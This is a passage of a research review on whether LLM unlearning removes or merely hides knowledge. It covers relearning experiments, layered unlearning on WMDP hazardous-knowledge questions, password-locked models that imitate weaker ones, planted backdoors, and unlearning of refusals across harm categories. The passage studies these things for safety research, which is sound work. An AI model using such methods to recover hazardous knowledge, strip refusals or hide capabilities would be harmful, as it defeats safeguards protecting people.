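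The names were random, so no general feature determined whose birthdays were hidden and whose were kept. The model must have learned something about individuals, yet retraining on some of the hidden birthdays also brought back the others. It may have recognised each person separately and used one shared inhibitor to suppress the birthdays. It could also have learned many small inhibitors that all failed under the same retraining.

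Deeb and Roger note that their test would probably miss facts that unlearning had hidden separately, each in a different part of the model, such as a different layer. Retraining on $T$ might then leave $V$ hidden even though the information was still there. The fine-grained experiment doesn't test this, because a single training run hid all the facts in the same half of the network. (Layered unlearning, a later method, creates several hiding mechanisms on purpose.) So a high recovery rate is good evidence that the facts survived, but a low one could mean either that they are gone or that unlearning hid each one separately.

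### Recovery from text that contains none of the facts

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that models can relearn forgotten facts from data that doesn't involve them. This is evidence against the idea that relearning works by switching off an inhibitor on forgotten facts, since the retraining data should then have to involve such facts. They used RMU and LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, to unlearn biology from two chat models, and then fine-tuned the models on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages. The table gives accuracy on biology questions in per cent.

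| Model and method | Original | Unlearned | Unlearned, when it answered | After web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, LLMU | 64.6 | 7.4 | 47.2 | 64.7 |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 64.6 | 9.7 | 38.6 | 59.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, LLMU | 69.6 | 11.7 | 57.2 | 71.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 69.6 | 13.6 | 34.2 | 69.5 |

The fine-tuning ran for 1,000 steps, but 100 were usually enough for full recovery. Doshi and Stickland infer that the models had learned a filter during unlearning and kept the knowledge.

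The fourth column makes this harder to interpret for LLMU. The unlearned models scored below the guessing rate because they often gave no usable answer. When the Llama model treated with LLMU did answer, it was right 57.2% of the time, so much of what training on web text restored may have been the tendency to give a usable answer. LLMU had also damaged the models more generally. The Zephyr model's perplexity on web text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, had risen from 7.9 to about two billion. Training on web text would repair that damage whether or not there was a filter.

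RMU gives better evidence for a filter. In a second experiment, on the WMDP questions, RMU raised Zephyr's perplexity on web text only from 7.90 to 8.49, but cut its accuracy on hazardous biology from 66.3% to 14.6%. On the questions the model did answer, it was right 39.1% of the time. Fine-tuning on web text brought accuracy back to 65.7%. RMU had done little general damage for this training to repair, so the training seems to have removed something that had hardly affected web text.

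In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of retraining data matters. They gave the model Yi-6B a hundred unlearning requests in a row, covering scientific abstracts and code, which reduced its accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to zero. They then retrained it on different amounts of data from three sources. This table gives the resulting accuracy on the forget set in per cent.

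| Amount of data, relative to the forget set | Forgotten data | Retained data | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

The first row resembles a $T$/$V$ test with a very small $T$. Even if the model got everything in the retrained tenth right, it must have scored about 64% on the other nine tenths. With this little retraining data, only forgotten data restores the model's accuracy, but almost any data does if there is enough of it. A researcher who retrained on a large $T$ without comparison data could easily credit the forgotten facts with an effect that almost any text would have had.

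Xu and colleagues also measured how far the average activations in each layer had moved from those of the original model. Unlearning produced a distance of 31.7. Full retraining reduced it to 2.2 with forgotten data, 7.5 with retained data and 9.1 with unrelated data, so accuracy returned as the activations moved back. This suggests a general return to the old state, but this model had also lost the knowledge it was meant to retain. Abstracts and code also share much of their vocabulary and structure, and a model can probably score well on them through general skill with text, so the experiment is weaker evidence about isolated facts.

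Retraining does not always return a model to its old state. Using a method that updates only selected influential weights, Xu and colleagues cut Yi-6B's forget accuracy to 27.8% and its retain accuracy from 65.5% to 51.4%. Retraining on unrelated data then raised forget accuracy only to 31.5%, and the activations hardly moved back. They call such forgetting "seemingly irreversible". The hedge is sensible because they did not retrain this model on forgotten data, and in their main experiments a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance.

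Low recovery can also mean that the model is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained a set of unlearned Llama 3.1 models. Those whose general behaviour had collapsed recovered little, while those with more targeted changes regained 27 to 30 percentage points. Xu and colleagues saw the same at high learning rates, where even retraining on the whole forget set left accuracy at about 2%.

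High recovery could come from learning the facts from scratch. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studied models of knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. A model that had never seen the forgotten facts also produced some of them after the same fine-tune, presumably by inferring them from related facts. The proper baseline is therefore a model that never learned the facts and gets the same retraining, as in Deeb and Roger's 31.2% control.

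### Shared topic or shared wording

Benign relearning occurs when training on harmless data brings back knowledge a model had forgotten. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that the wording of the harmless data matters more than whether it covers the same topic as the forgotten knowledge, a common earlier explanation.

Yoon and colleagues began with BLUR, a benchmark on which retraining texts closer in topic to the unlearned material had restored more of it. The texts differed in length, so some models had received more training steps than others. Recovery also rose and fell during training, and BLUR measured it only at the end. When they gave every text the same number of steps and recorded peak recovery, most of the advantage of close topics disappeared. "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much knowledge about Harry Potter as passages about Harry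 Potter did.

Their main experiment uses TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They took a Llama 2 model that had learned all the answers, then made it unlearn ten of the authors. The test questions ask for an author's full name, given details such as a place and date of birth. One retraining set contained all the other questions about the same ten authors, on subjects such as their awards or parents. The other contained full-name questions about authors the model had not unlearned.

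To measure similarity of wording, Yoon and colleagues count the single-character edits $d(s_1,s_2)$ needed to turn one text into the other and compute

$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)} .$$

The full-name questions had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors.

In Deeb and Roger's terms, the questions about the same authors are the natural $T$, since the model had unlearned them together with the names. Retraining on them restored none of the names. In one comparison, the share of forgotten names that the model produced was still zero after 11, 23, 35 and 47 retraining steps. When the model was retrained on full-name questions about other authors instead, the share was 20%, 80%, 70% and 70%. With only ten unlearned authors, each name changes the share by at least 10 percentage points, but the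 contrast is large. A model that had never learned the ten authors produced none of their names after either kind of retraining.

The questions about the same authors even contained the names, but they gave the name and required some other fact, whereas the test gave other facts and required the name. This difference may be part of the reason those questions failed.

Yoon and colleagues found that the gradients of the full-name questions were closer to those of the test questions, as the first-order formula requires for transfer. An answer such as "The full name of the author is …" consists of a template, which recurs across authors, and a name. Unlearning had made the template much less probable but had suppressed the name less. When the researchers supplied the template in the prompt, the unlearned model completed about 90% of the names without any retraining.

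In this experiment, something like a single inhibitor acted on the opening words of an answer. This corresponds to the last of the three steps in refusal described earlier (recognising, deciding, producing the words). The inhibitor was shared because the questions in the data set asked for every name in nearly the same way. A researcher who saw only the transfer might have concluded that the model stores authors' names together.

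To break the pattern, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase each question to be forgotten differently before unlearning. The model then suppressed names and templates about equally. Supplying the template recovered 30% of the names after 25 unlearning steps and none later, and retraining on full-name questions no longer restored names once unlearning had run for 50 steps. The change also did less harm to the rest of the model. On one measure of how well its answers about retained authors matched the correct ones, it scored 0.41, compared with 0.10 after ordinary unlearning. The lower score calls for caution about the main result, because a model that has also largely forgotten the retained authors has much general damage for retraining to repair.

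### How far the wording explanation reaches

Two further experiments concern knowledge from pretraining. In one, Yoon and colleagues unlearned Harry Potter trivia from Llama 2. Retraining on passages about the character had little effect, although they contained full or partial answers to five of the ten test questions. Retraining on questions of the same form about other fictional worlds, such as "What is Frodo Baggins's birthday?", had a strong effect and sometimes raised scores above those of the original model. This supports the wording explanation well, because only the passages contained answers.

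The other experiment is less clear. Zephyr unlearned a collection of biomedical articles and was tested on a review of the enzymes ACE and ACE2. Yoon and colleagues took sentences from the review and replaced the key terms with nonsense, so that one enzyme now "cleaves the meadow lattice". After about 24 training steps on this text, the model had regained nearly all the forgotten information. Training on questions worded like the test questions, but about music and stars, restored much less. However, the nonsense text still contained "ACE", "cleaves", "catalytic" and "ion", while the music questions contained no biochemistry, so shared vocabulary could explain the difference as well as shared syntax could.

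The similarity scores for the filler text are also hard to interpret. For Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum" scored 0.182, between 0.189 for passages about the character and 0.177 for passages about wizards in general. Yoon and colleagues use these nearly equal scores to explain the nearly equal recovery. But filler text and English trivia questions share hardly any syntax, and any two unrelated texts may score about 0.18. A general return toward the original model seems a more natural explanation.

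Shared wording alone cannot explain the order of recovery across Deeb and Roger's four data sets. The birthday questions are the most uniform, since they all have the form "When was this person born?", yet they showed the least recovery for two methods. MMLU mixes questions about wattmeters with questions about political leaders, and its held-out subject group recovered almost completely. Some of MMLU's shared wording could come from the multiple-choice format, but the birthday questions had the same format.

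Yoon and colleagues also compared unlearning with training the model to reply "I don't know" or to prefer a refusal. The models trained to decline stopped giving the names sooner, but retraining on full-name questions brought nearly all the names back within a few steps. Unlearning with gradient ascent or a related method was harder to reverse. This may be the most relevant comparison for safety behaviour, since refusal training also teaches one kind of reply to many different requests.

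### One inhibitor, many fragile ones, or a return to the old weights

Recovery of $V$ after retraining on $T$ has at least three possible explanations. Unlearning may have added one inhibitor that covers all the facts. It may have added many inhibitors, each so fragile that almost any training breaks it. Or retraining may have moved the model back toward its original weights, undoing whatever the unlearning did.

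*Erase or Hide?* (2025) provides direct evidence for inhibitors of some kind. It traced which neurons influence the answers of unlearned models and found that common unlearning methods leave the target knowledge in place and create new neurons that suppress it. Retraining on private or harmless data then exposed the knowledge again. The result does not settle how many separate inhibitors there are.

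If there were many fragile inhibitors, small disturbances unrelated to the facts should disable them. The recovery within 100 steps of training on web text fits this prediction, particularly for RMU on Zephyr, where the general damage was small. Xu and colleagues instead disturbed a collapsed Yi-6B model by storing its weights at lower precision, which changes nearly all of them slightly. Forget accuracy stayed at zero, although they cite earlier work in which lowering the precision did restore forgotten knowledge. Their retraining results are also evidence against extreme fragility. Training on a small amount of data restored 67% accuracy when the examples were forgotten ones and none when they were unrelated, so the content of the training data mattered in that model.

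A single inhibitor is most plausible for RMU, which hides all forgotten texts in the same way, by pushing their activations toward one random vector. This would explain why the hidden birthdays came back only after RMU, since the other two methods work on each answer separately. It would also fit the results of another paper. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) unlearned hazardous biology and computer security with methods that also redirect activations, and found that fine-tuning on forgotten material from one field restored knowledge in the other. But a shared inhibitor of this kind doesn't explain why pretrained facts came back after all three methods.

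*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that covers more of these cases. Xiao and colleagues recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on the forget set and found that most of the variation lies along a few dominant directions, which many facts share. The rest is spread across many minor directions, which they associate with individual examples. Unlearning mostly changed the activations along the dominant directions, and retraining on $T$ often reversed more than 90% of that change. The changes along minor directions were more likely to persist.

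They derive this from a linear approximation like the one in the previous section. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along direction $k$, then after $n$ retraining steps the share of the change that retraining has reversed is about

$$R_k \approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,n},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. Take a dominant direction and a minor one with a hundredth of its variance. By the time retraining has reversed 95% of the change along the dominant direction, it has reversed only about 3% along the minor one.

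This makes it hard to distinguish a single inhibitor from a return to the old weights. Suppose unlearning hides all the facts by shifting activations along a few shared directions. The shift is then a common inhibitor, and removing it partly restores the original model. Training on unrelated text can also remove the shift, if that text uses the same directions and the original model handled it better than the unlearned model does. Retraining on $T$ would just remove the shift more efficiently, as in Xu and colleagues' table.

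Xiao and colleagues tested the account by designing unlearning methods that avoid the dominant directions and running the $T$/$V$ test with 80% of the facts in $T$. On the Years data, ordinary RMU cut accuracy from 68.4% to 33.0%, and retraining on $T$ raised it to 64.3%. They also combined RMU with their method and an earlier one called CIR, which removes dominant components from the gradients. This combination cut accuracy to 31.7%, and retraining raised it only to 33.7%. Most of the added resistance to retraining came from CIR, since with CIR alone accuracy rose only to 37.4%.

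A comparison on the computer-security questions better isolates the effect of their own method. They varied only which 32 directions the unlearning had to avoid. After retraining on $T$, accuracy rose by 5.7 points when the unlearning had avoided the dominant directions, 17.4 points when it had avoided middle-ranking ones, and 17.7 points when it had avoided random ones. So how much $V$ recovers depends on how the unlearning spreads its changes, even with the same model and facts.

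On the question of one mechanism or many, the $T$/$V$ test therefore measures how the model hides the facts and shows very little about how it stores them. The birthdays were independent by design, yet they still came back together after RMU. The test is also hard to interpret when $V$ stays lost, as it does when Xiao and colleagues steer unlearning toward minor directions or Yoon and colleagues rephrase every question. Both groups read this as more thorough forgetting, but a model that had learned to suppress each fact separately would give the same result. Deeb and Roger said their test would probably miss this case.

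## Models built with one or several hiding mechanisms

The best way to find out what a transfer test can detect is to run it on models whose number of inhibitors is already known. The test should give different results on a model built with one inhibitor and a model built with several. Such models are hard to make because training controls a model's behaviour but only indirectly controls the mechanism behind it, though several groups have come close.

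In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to build a model with several hiding mechanisms. They started from Deeb and Roger's finding that relearning some forgotten facts brings back the others. They suspected that ordinary unlearning adds one inhibitor covering the whole forget set, so any relearning that removes it restores all the facts. They designed layered unlearning, a procedure that should make a model learn several inhibitors, and tested whether relearning some facts still brought back the others.

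### Forgetting in stages

Let A and B be two parts of the material to forget, and R the retain set. Ordinary unlearning trains the model to forget A and B together while keeping R. Layered unlearning has two stages:

1. Train the model to forget A while keeping B and R.
2. Train the resulting model to forget A and B while keeping only R.

In stage 1, an inhibitor that suppressed both parts would damage B, and training would correct the damage. The model therefore has to learn an inhibitor, $I_A$, that suppresses only A. In stage 2, only B still needs suppressing. The model can use an inhibitor specific to B, $I_B$, or a broad one that acts on both parts, $I_{AB}$.

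Suppose that relearning a part removes every inhibitor that acts on it and leaves the others in place. The pattern of transfer then depends on which inhibitors the model has:

| Inhibitors in the model | Relearning A restores B | Relearning B restores A |
|---|---|---|
| $I_{AB}$ only (ordinary unlearning) | Yes | Yes |
| $I_A$ and $I_{AB}$ | Yes | No |
| $I_A$ and $I_B$ | No | No |

The middle row shows one-way transfer. Both inhibitors in this row suppress A, so relearning A has to remove both, and removing $I_{AB}$ also frees B. Relearning B removes only $I_{AB}$. A stays hidden because $I_A$, which never acted on B, is still in place. With three parts, the model forgets A in the first stage, A and B in the second, and all three in the third. If each stage adds a broad inhibitor, relearning any part should also free the parts added later and leave the earlier ones hidden.

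The argument depends on the assumption about relearning. If relearning B added an override, this could free A even with $I_A$ intact.

### Two small models

Qian and colleagues first tried the procedure on a classifier that sorts points in a plane into clusters and background. The classifier has a bias and 144 weights on a 12-by-12 grid. Each grid weight raises or lowers the score of nearby points. A, B and R each consist of five randomly placed clusters. To unlearn A and B, they trained the classifier to label their points as background, which reduced accuracy on both to 0.02 or less.

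Their other small model is a transformer with a single attention layer, trained on sequences of the letters a, b and r in which a and b are nearly always followed by r. Task A is to predict what follows a, and task B is to predict what follows b. Unlearning a task means training the model to treat all three letters as equally likely, which lowered accuracy from 0.91 to about 0.33. The table gives the accuracy on the part the researchers did not reteach, averaged over ten runs.

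| Model | Relearned | Tested | After ordinary unlearning | After layered unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A | B | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Classifier | B | A | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Transformer | A | B | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Transformer | B | A | 0.76 | 0.51 |

The classifier shows the predicted one-way transfer very clearly, and its weights explain why. In a simplified version, the researchers put A in the centre of the plane and B in a ring around it. Stage 1 lowered the central weights and raised the weights around them to preserve B. Stage 2 left this difference in place, so relearning B raised the scores in the ring but didn't raise those in the centre enough to recover A.

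However, unlike isolated facts, neighbouring clusters in a plane share grid weights, so they are not independent. Transfer fell sharply when the researchers kept neighbours in the same part. Relearning B after ordinary unlearning also reduced accuracy on the retain task, which includes recognising background, from 0.96 to 0.80. Some of the transfer may therefore come from a general rise in scores, as with the shared weight in the additive model.

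In the transformer, the barrier works in both directions, which under the scheme above means separate inhibitors for A and B. They can't be completely separate, though, because after layered unlearning, relearning one task still restored about a third of what the other had lost, compared with about three quarters after ordinary unlearning.

Qian and colleagues moved parts of the layered transformer into the ordinarily unlearned one to find where the resistance lies. Before relearning, all the hybrids performed about equally badly on A and B. After relearning A, accuracy on B was 0.78 with no transplanted parts, 0.83 with only the layered model's input and output embeddings, and 0.55 with its attention weights. This is good causal evidence that the resistance is in the attention weights, but it doesn't show that they contain two distinct inhibitors. A version of the model without an attention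 layer showed little or no transfer even after ordinary unlearning, probably because each letter then depends mostly on its own embedding.

### Hazardous knowledge in a language model

Qian and colleagues then applied the method to Zephyr-7B and the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge, which they split at random into parts A, B and C. The unlearning method was RMU, which pushes activations toward a random vector. They retrained the model on either the multiple-choice questions for a part or raw text covering the same material, and recorded the best accuracy it reached on the questions for the other parts, where guessing gives 0.25.

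| Relearned | Tested | Ordinary, questions | Layered, questions | Ordinary, raw text | Layered, raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| A | C | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| B | C | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| B | A | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| C | B | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| C | A | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

With questions as the training data, the results follow the predicted pattern. Relearning A restores the later parts about as well after layered unlearning as after ordinary unlearning, or slightly better. Layering makes a difference when the researchers relearn a later part and test an earlier one, and the difference is largest when they relearn C and test A.

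Retraining on raw text about C raises the figure for A from 0.26 to 0.36. A researcher who had only the 0.26 would probably conclude that the model no longer knew the material in A. The difference is greater in a version with four parts, where relearning B from questions brought A to 0.29 and relearning B from raw text brought it to 0.51, more than the 0.47 after ordinary unlearning. Lack of transfer in one training format is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge is gone, and it would be safer to try several formats. Raw text isn't always the stronger choice. On the Years data, relearning B from raw text brought A to only 0.33 in the layered model, compared with 0.40 from questions.

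Raw text could also have taught the model something new about A, since a passage contains more information than a question. As with Deeb and Roger's pretrained facts, there is no control model to rule this out.

The accuracy before relearning is another sign that the knowledge survived. After layered unlearning, the model scored 0.15 on A, whereas a model that had lost the material would score about 0.25 by guessing. With about 245 questions in each part, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, so the model probably retained some information about which answers were right. The low starting score also matters when measuring transfer. Relearning C from questions raised accuracy on A by 0.11 in the layered model and by 0.16 in the ordinary one, but nearly all of the 0.11 was a return to the guessing level. When Qian and colleagues count only gains above that level, the layered model regained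 6% as much as the ordinary one when relearning from questions, and 48% as much when relearning from raw text.

Qian and colleagues ran a control that bears on whether forgotten facts return together after RMU because they share one random vector. They gave each part its own vector but unlearned all three parts at once. Relearning C from questions still brought A to 0.40, so separate vectors were not enough to create separate barriers, and the staged training made the difference.

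### Inferred inhibitors and observed suppression

Qian and colleagues infer the separate inhibitors in the layered Zephyr model from the pattern of transfer. Nobody has observed them, and other arrangements could produce the same pattern. Layered unlearning trains the model to forget A in all three stages, B in two and C in one, and the accuracies before relearning follow this order, at 0.15, 0.24 and 0.33. A single inhibitor that suppressed A most strongly and C least would also produce one-way transfer. Relearning C would weaken it just enough to free C, leaving A hidden, while relearning A would have to weaken it much further and would free all three.

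Qian and colleagues say that ordinary unlearning does not find the same solutions as layered unlearning, however long it runs. This suggests that the amount of training is not the whole explanation. The model could still have a single inhibitor of uneven strength, though, because layered unlearning also distributes the training unevenly.

The pattern also depends on the unlearning method. With SimNPO, which makes the forgotten text less probable, layering reduced transfer in both directions. Relearning C brought accuracy on A to 0.52 after ordinary unlearning and 0.42 after layered unlearning, and relearning A brought accuracy on C to 0.50 and 0.41. The reasoning about inhibitors would imply that SimNPO produced more specific ones than RMU did, but a weaker shared inhibitor seems just as likely because all four accuracies are far above guessing.

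*Erase or Hide?* comes closer to observing inhibitors in language models. It scores each neuron's influence on a forgotten answer by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of the answer's probability. The score is positive if the neuron supports the answer and negative if the neuron suppresses it. After unlearning in Llama 3.2 3B, suppression had generally grown more than support had fallen. Most of the new suppression was in the parts of the attention layers that determine which tokens attend to which. This fits the transplant results in the small transformer, though the two models are so different that it may be a coincidence.

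The same study found below-chance performance in the model's intermediate layers. After unlearning by gradient difference, the researchers converted these layers' activations into word predictions and compared the correct answer with a random wrong one. In layers 18 to 27, the correct answer scored higher only about 20% of the time, whereas the rate would be 50% for a model without the knowledge.

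They also tried to prevent the suppression. After unlearning with gradient difference, relearning a tenth of the forgotten facts restored 48.1% accuracy on the remainder. When they penalised the growth of negative influence during unlearning, relearning restored only 14.8%. This is better evidence than the scores alone that suppression makes recovery easy. But the scores are averages over the whole forget set, so they don't show whether different facts have different suppressors.

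### Separate locks that open together

Layered unlearning produced less transfer where its designers expected separate mechanisms. Some earlier models had separate mechanisms by design and showed transfer anyway.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether fine-tuning could reveal abilities that ordinary prompts did not. The models were trained to do well on a task only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to unlock the hidden ability, and examples from one domain usually unlocked the others. This transfer between domains largely held even when each domain had its own password, although the results varied between MMLU subjects.

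The usual inference from this transfer would be that the model had one lock, although the researchers had tried to install several. The model may never have learned fully separate locks. The locks were less effective when each domain had its own password, and Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that giving correct answers in general may be more salient to a model than giving correct answers in biology. Or the locks may have been separate, and the fine-tuning may have overridden them all. The password experiments cannot distinguish these two explanations, but in either case a researcher who used the transfer to count the passwords would get the wrong number.

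In experiments on small transformers, locks present from the start of training took two to four times as much data to open as locks added by fine-tuning. Models usually learn refusal late in training, so it may resemble the more fragile locks added by fine-tuning.

Backdoors offer a similar test with more items. A backdoor is a hidden response that a model gives when the prompt contains a certain trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted up to four backdoors at once in Qwen3-8B and then removed one whose trigger they knew. This also disabled the other backdoors in 52 of 60 cases. The removal stopped the responses, but the model's activations could still contain traces of trigger recognition.

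In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested how removing each of eight backdoors affected the other seven, in each of six models. Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. Two backdoors switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two forced upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model on ordinary text that contained the trigger with nothing unusual after it. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on text without triggers left all eight intact, so this was not gradual forgetting.

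Most of the transfer was roughly symmetric, but the fixed-sentence backdoors were an exception in every model. Removing them weakened some of the other backdoors, but they stayed at almost full strength when the others were removed. In the Llama and Qwen models, the researchers had planted all eight backdoors in a single training run without stages, so one-way transfer can arise without layering. Bouger and colleagues think that the fixed-sentence backdoors may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism, so that removing them changes parts the other backdoors also need. Unequal sensitivity to a shared weight, as in the fraud and hate speech example above, would also produce one-way transfer.

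They also compared how each removal shifted the activations. The closer the shift from removing one backdoor was to the shift from removing another, the more the first removal weakened the second backdoor, with rank correlations around 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models. Some of this correlation is expected, since any training that stops the response to a trigger must change what the model computes after that trigger.

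The similarity of the triggers is a larger problem when counting mechanisms. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to ignore any sequence of three unusual words. The transfer would then come from something the model learned during removal, and the original backdoors could have been entirely separate.

### Networks whose weights can be read

For all the language models above, researchers know how they trained the model but have to guess what it learned. With smaller networks, they can check what was learned. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) did this early on in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using transformers that they had either compiled from a known program or trained on strings from an artificial grammar. One model could count the letter a in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count b instead. When the training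 strings always contained one more b than a, the model could get the right answer by still counting a and adding one.

Jain and colleagues call a small addition of this kind a wrapper. When they fine-tuned with a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old count, and a simple classifier could still recover that count from the activations. Retraining on the old task also restored it quickly. These early experiments showed that fine-tuning can hide an ability without removing it, but each hid only one ability, so they could not show whether several would share a wrapper.

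The researchers fine-tuned some models that wrote children's stories to stop writing plot twists, then retrained them to write twists again. As a control, they gave the same retraining to a model that had never been trained on stories with twists. Two of the fine-tuned models started with twists in 12% of their stories, the same as the control. After 30 steps they had reached 56% and 44%, while the control had reached 31%. Their faster progress is evidence that they had kept some knowledge of twists, but the control also improved quickly with no such knowledge to recover.

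*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) took the approach further with networks of only two layers. The networks compute whether a set of true-or-false variables satisfies at least one of several clauses, such as "$x_6$, $x_{15}$, $x_{11}$ and $x_{10}$ are all true". A researcher can read the clauses directly from the trained first-layer weights. Some neurons detect particular clauses, and others suppress false positives. Each clause is an item that the network can unlearn separately.

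Kodama and colleagues erased a clause in three ways. Gradient ascent makes the correct answer for the clause less likely. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on the clause, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original network. Distillation trains a network from random weights to imitate the old one on data that leaves the clause out. They then retrained each network for up to 60 passes through the data and noted when it again recognised 80% of the examples that satisfied the erased clause. No two clauses in these networks shared a variable.

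| Erasing method | Median passes, retrained on the erased clause | Median passes, retrained on other clauses | Not recovered from other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 | 54% |
| Task vector | 10 | 14 | 17% |
| Distillation | 17 | None recovered | 100% |

After gradient ascent and the task-vector method, the weights encoding the clause had hardly changed direction, and training on unrelated clauses often revived it. The same training did not produce the clause in the distilled network, which had never learned it, as one would want from a test of whether knowledge survives. But the distilled network also failed to learn the clause from data that covered all the clauses, including that one. Its failure on unrelated data may therefore reflect slow learning as much as absent knowledge.

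When clauses did share variables, recovery was more common, and only 17% of the gradient-ascent networks failed to recover when trained on other clauses. The first-order formula predicts this, since overlapping inputs have more similar gradients. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) reports similarly strong recovery in image classifiers, where accuracy on the forgotten images rose from around 50% to nearly 100% after training on retained images alone.

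Because Kodama and colleagues could read the weights, they could ask how the clause came back. For each neuron and clause, let $d_0$ be the difference between the erased and original weights, and $d_f$ the change during retraining. They split $d_f$ into a part parallel to $d_0$ and a part perpendicular to it, and computed

$$\frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel}\rVert}{\lVert d_f\rVert}.$$

If retraining moved the weights at random, this fraction would average about 0.4 for clauses of four variables and 0.3 for clauses of eight. After task-vector erasure and retraining on unrelated clauses, it was at least 0.99 for the erased clause. After gradient ascent and the same retraining, it was at least 0.98 for the erased clause, but as low as 0.77 for the other clauses. Kodama and colleagues conclude that the clause returns because retraining reverses the erasure, not just because small random changes break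 a fragile inhibitor.

The evidence against random changes is strong, but the evidence for a targeted reversal is weaker because the variables within a clause are interchangeable. Almost any training that affects a clause should move all of its weights by similar amounts, so erasure and retraining may move them along the same line for that reason alone. The fraction also does not distinguish backward from forward movement along the line, although the return of the clause suggests the movement is mostly backward.

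Retraining on unrelated clauses moved the weights for the erased clause about as much as those for other clauses, in both detecting and suppressing neurons. If retraining had restored the clause by switching off a single inhibitor, the change should have been concentrated in the neurons that made up that inhibitor. A broad return toward the old weights explains the recovery better in these networks, at least after task-vector erasure, and it does not require either one inhibitor or many.

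## Removing refusal in one harm category and measuring the others

A transfer test on refusal has no known answer to check against, unlike the tests on models with planted passwords or backdoors, because nobody decides in advance how many mechanisms a chat model will use to refuse harmful requests. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*. They weakened refusal in one harm category and then measured it in seven, including that one.

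The trained category was either cybersecurity or "safety", which here means physical safety. Their main method was unlearning. They collected the model's own refusals in that category and trained the model to make them less probable. The training data contained no harmful answers, which helps in a transfer test because the model can't have learned a generally harmful style from them. For comparison, they fine-tuned models on compliant answers. They call the loss of refusal in other categories emergent misalignment, though most of their tests count only refusals.

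The table gives Mistral's refusal rates in per cent.

| | Cybersecurity | Safety | Bias | Toxicity | Medical and legal | Privacy | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.0 | 94.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 45.8 | 28.0 | 22.8 |
| After unlearning cybersecurity refusals | 6.0 | 64.0 | 94.5 | 99.0 | 39.6 | 28.0 | 23.7 |
| After unlearning safety refusals | 10.0 | 36.6 | 39.5 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 9.5 | 16.7 |

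Training on the cybersecurity category removed 91% of cybersecurity refusals, 32% of safety refusals and 2% of bias refusals. From this result alone, a researcher would probably conclude that cybersecurity shares something with safety and very little with the other categories. Training on the safety category removed 61% of safety refusals, 59% of bias refusals and 85% of cybersecurity refusals, which looks much more like a single mechanism. Oddly, cybersecurity lost a larger share of its refusals than safety did, even though cybersecurity was held out of the training data.

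### Starting rates and the choice of scale

Much of this oddity disappears when refusal is measured in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a refusal rate $p$. Mistral refused only 67% of cybersecurity requests to begin with, so many of those refusals were probably close calls that a small change could reverse. Log-odds allow for this. If training lowered the model's score for refusing by the same amount on every prompt, the log-odds would fall by roughly the same amount in every category. The drops would not match exactly because a refusal rate averages over prompts that the model refuses with very different probabilities.

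For the five categories that changed most after safety training, the three ways of measuring the fall give different rankings:

| Category | Fall in percentage points | Share of refusals lost | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (trained) | 57.5 | 61% | 3.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0 | 85% | 2.9 |
| Bias | 57.0 | 59% | 3.7 |
| Medical and legal | 29.2 | 64% | 1.4 |
| Privacy | 18.5 | 66% | 1.3 |

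Three held-out categories lost a larger share of their refusals than safety did, but only bias fell further in log-odds. A uniform fall of 3.3 in log-odds would have taken cybersecurity refusals to 7%, close to the observed 10%, so we don't need to assume that safety training acts more strongly on cybersecurity than on safety itself. The same fall would have taken privacy refusals to about 1%, but the model still refused 9.5% of those requests.

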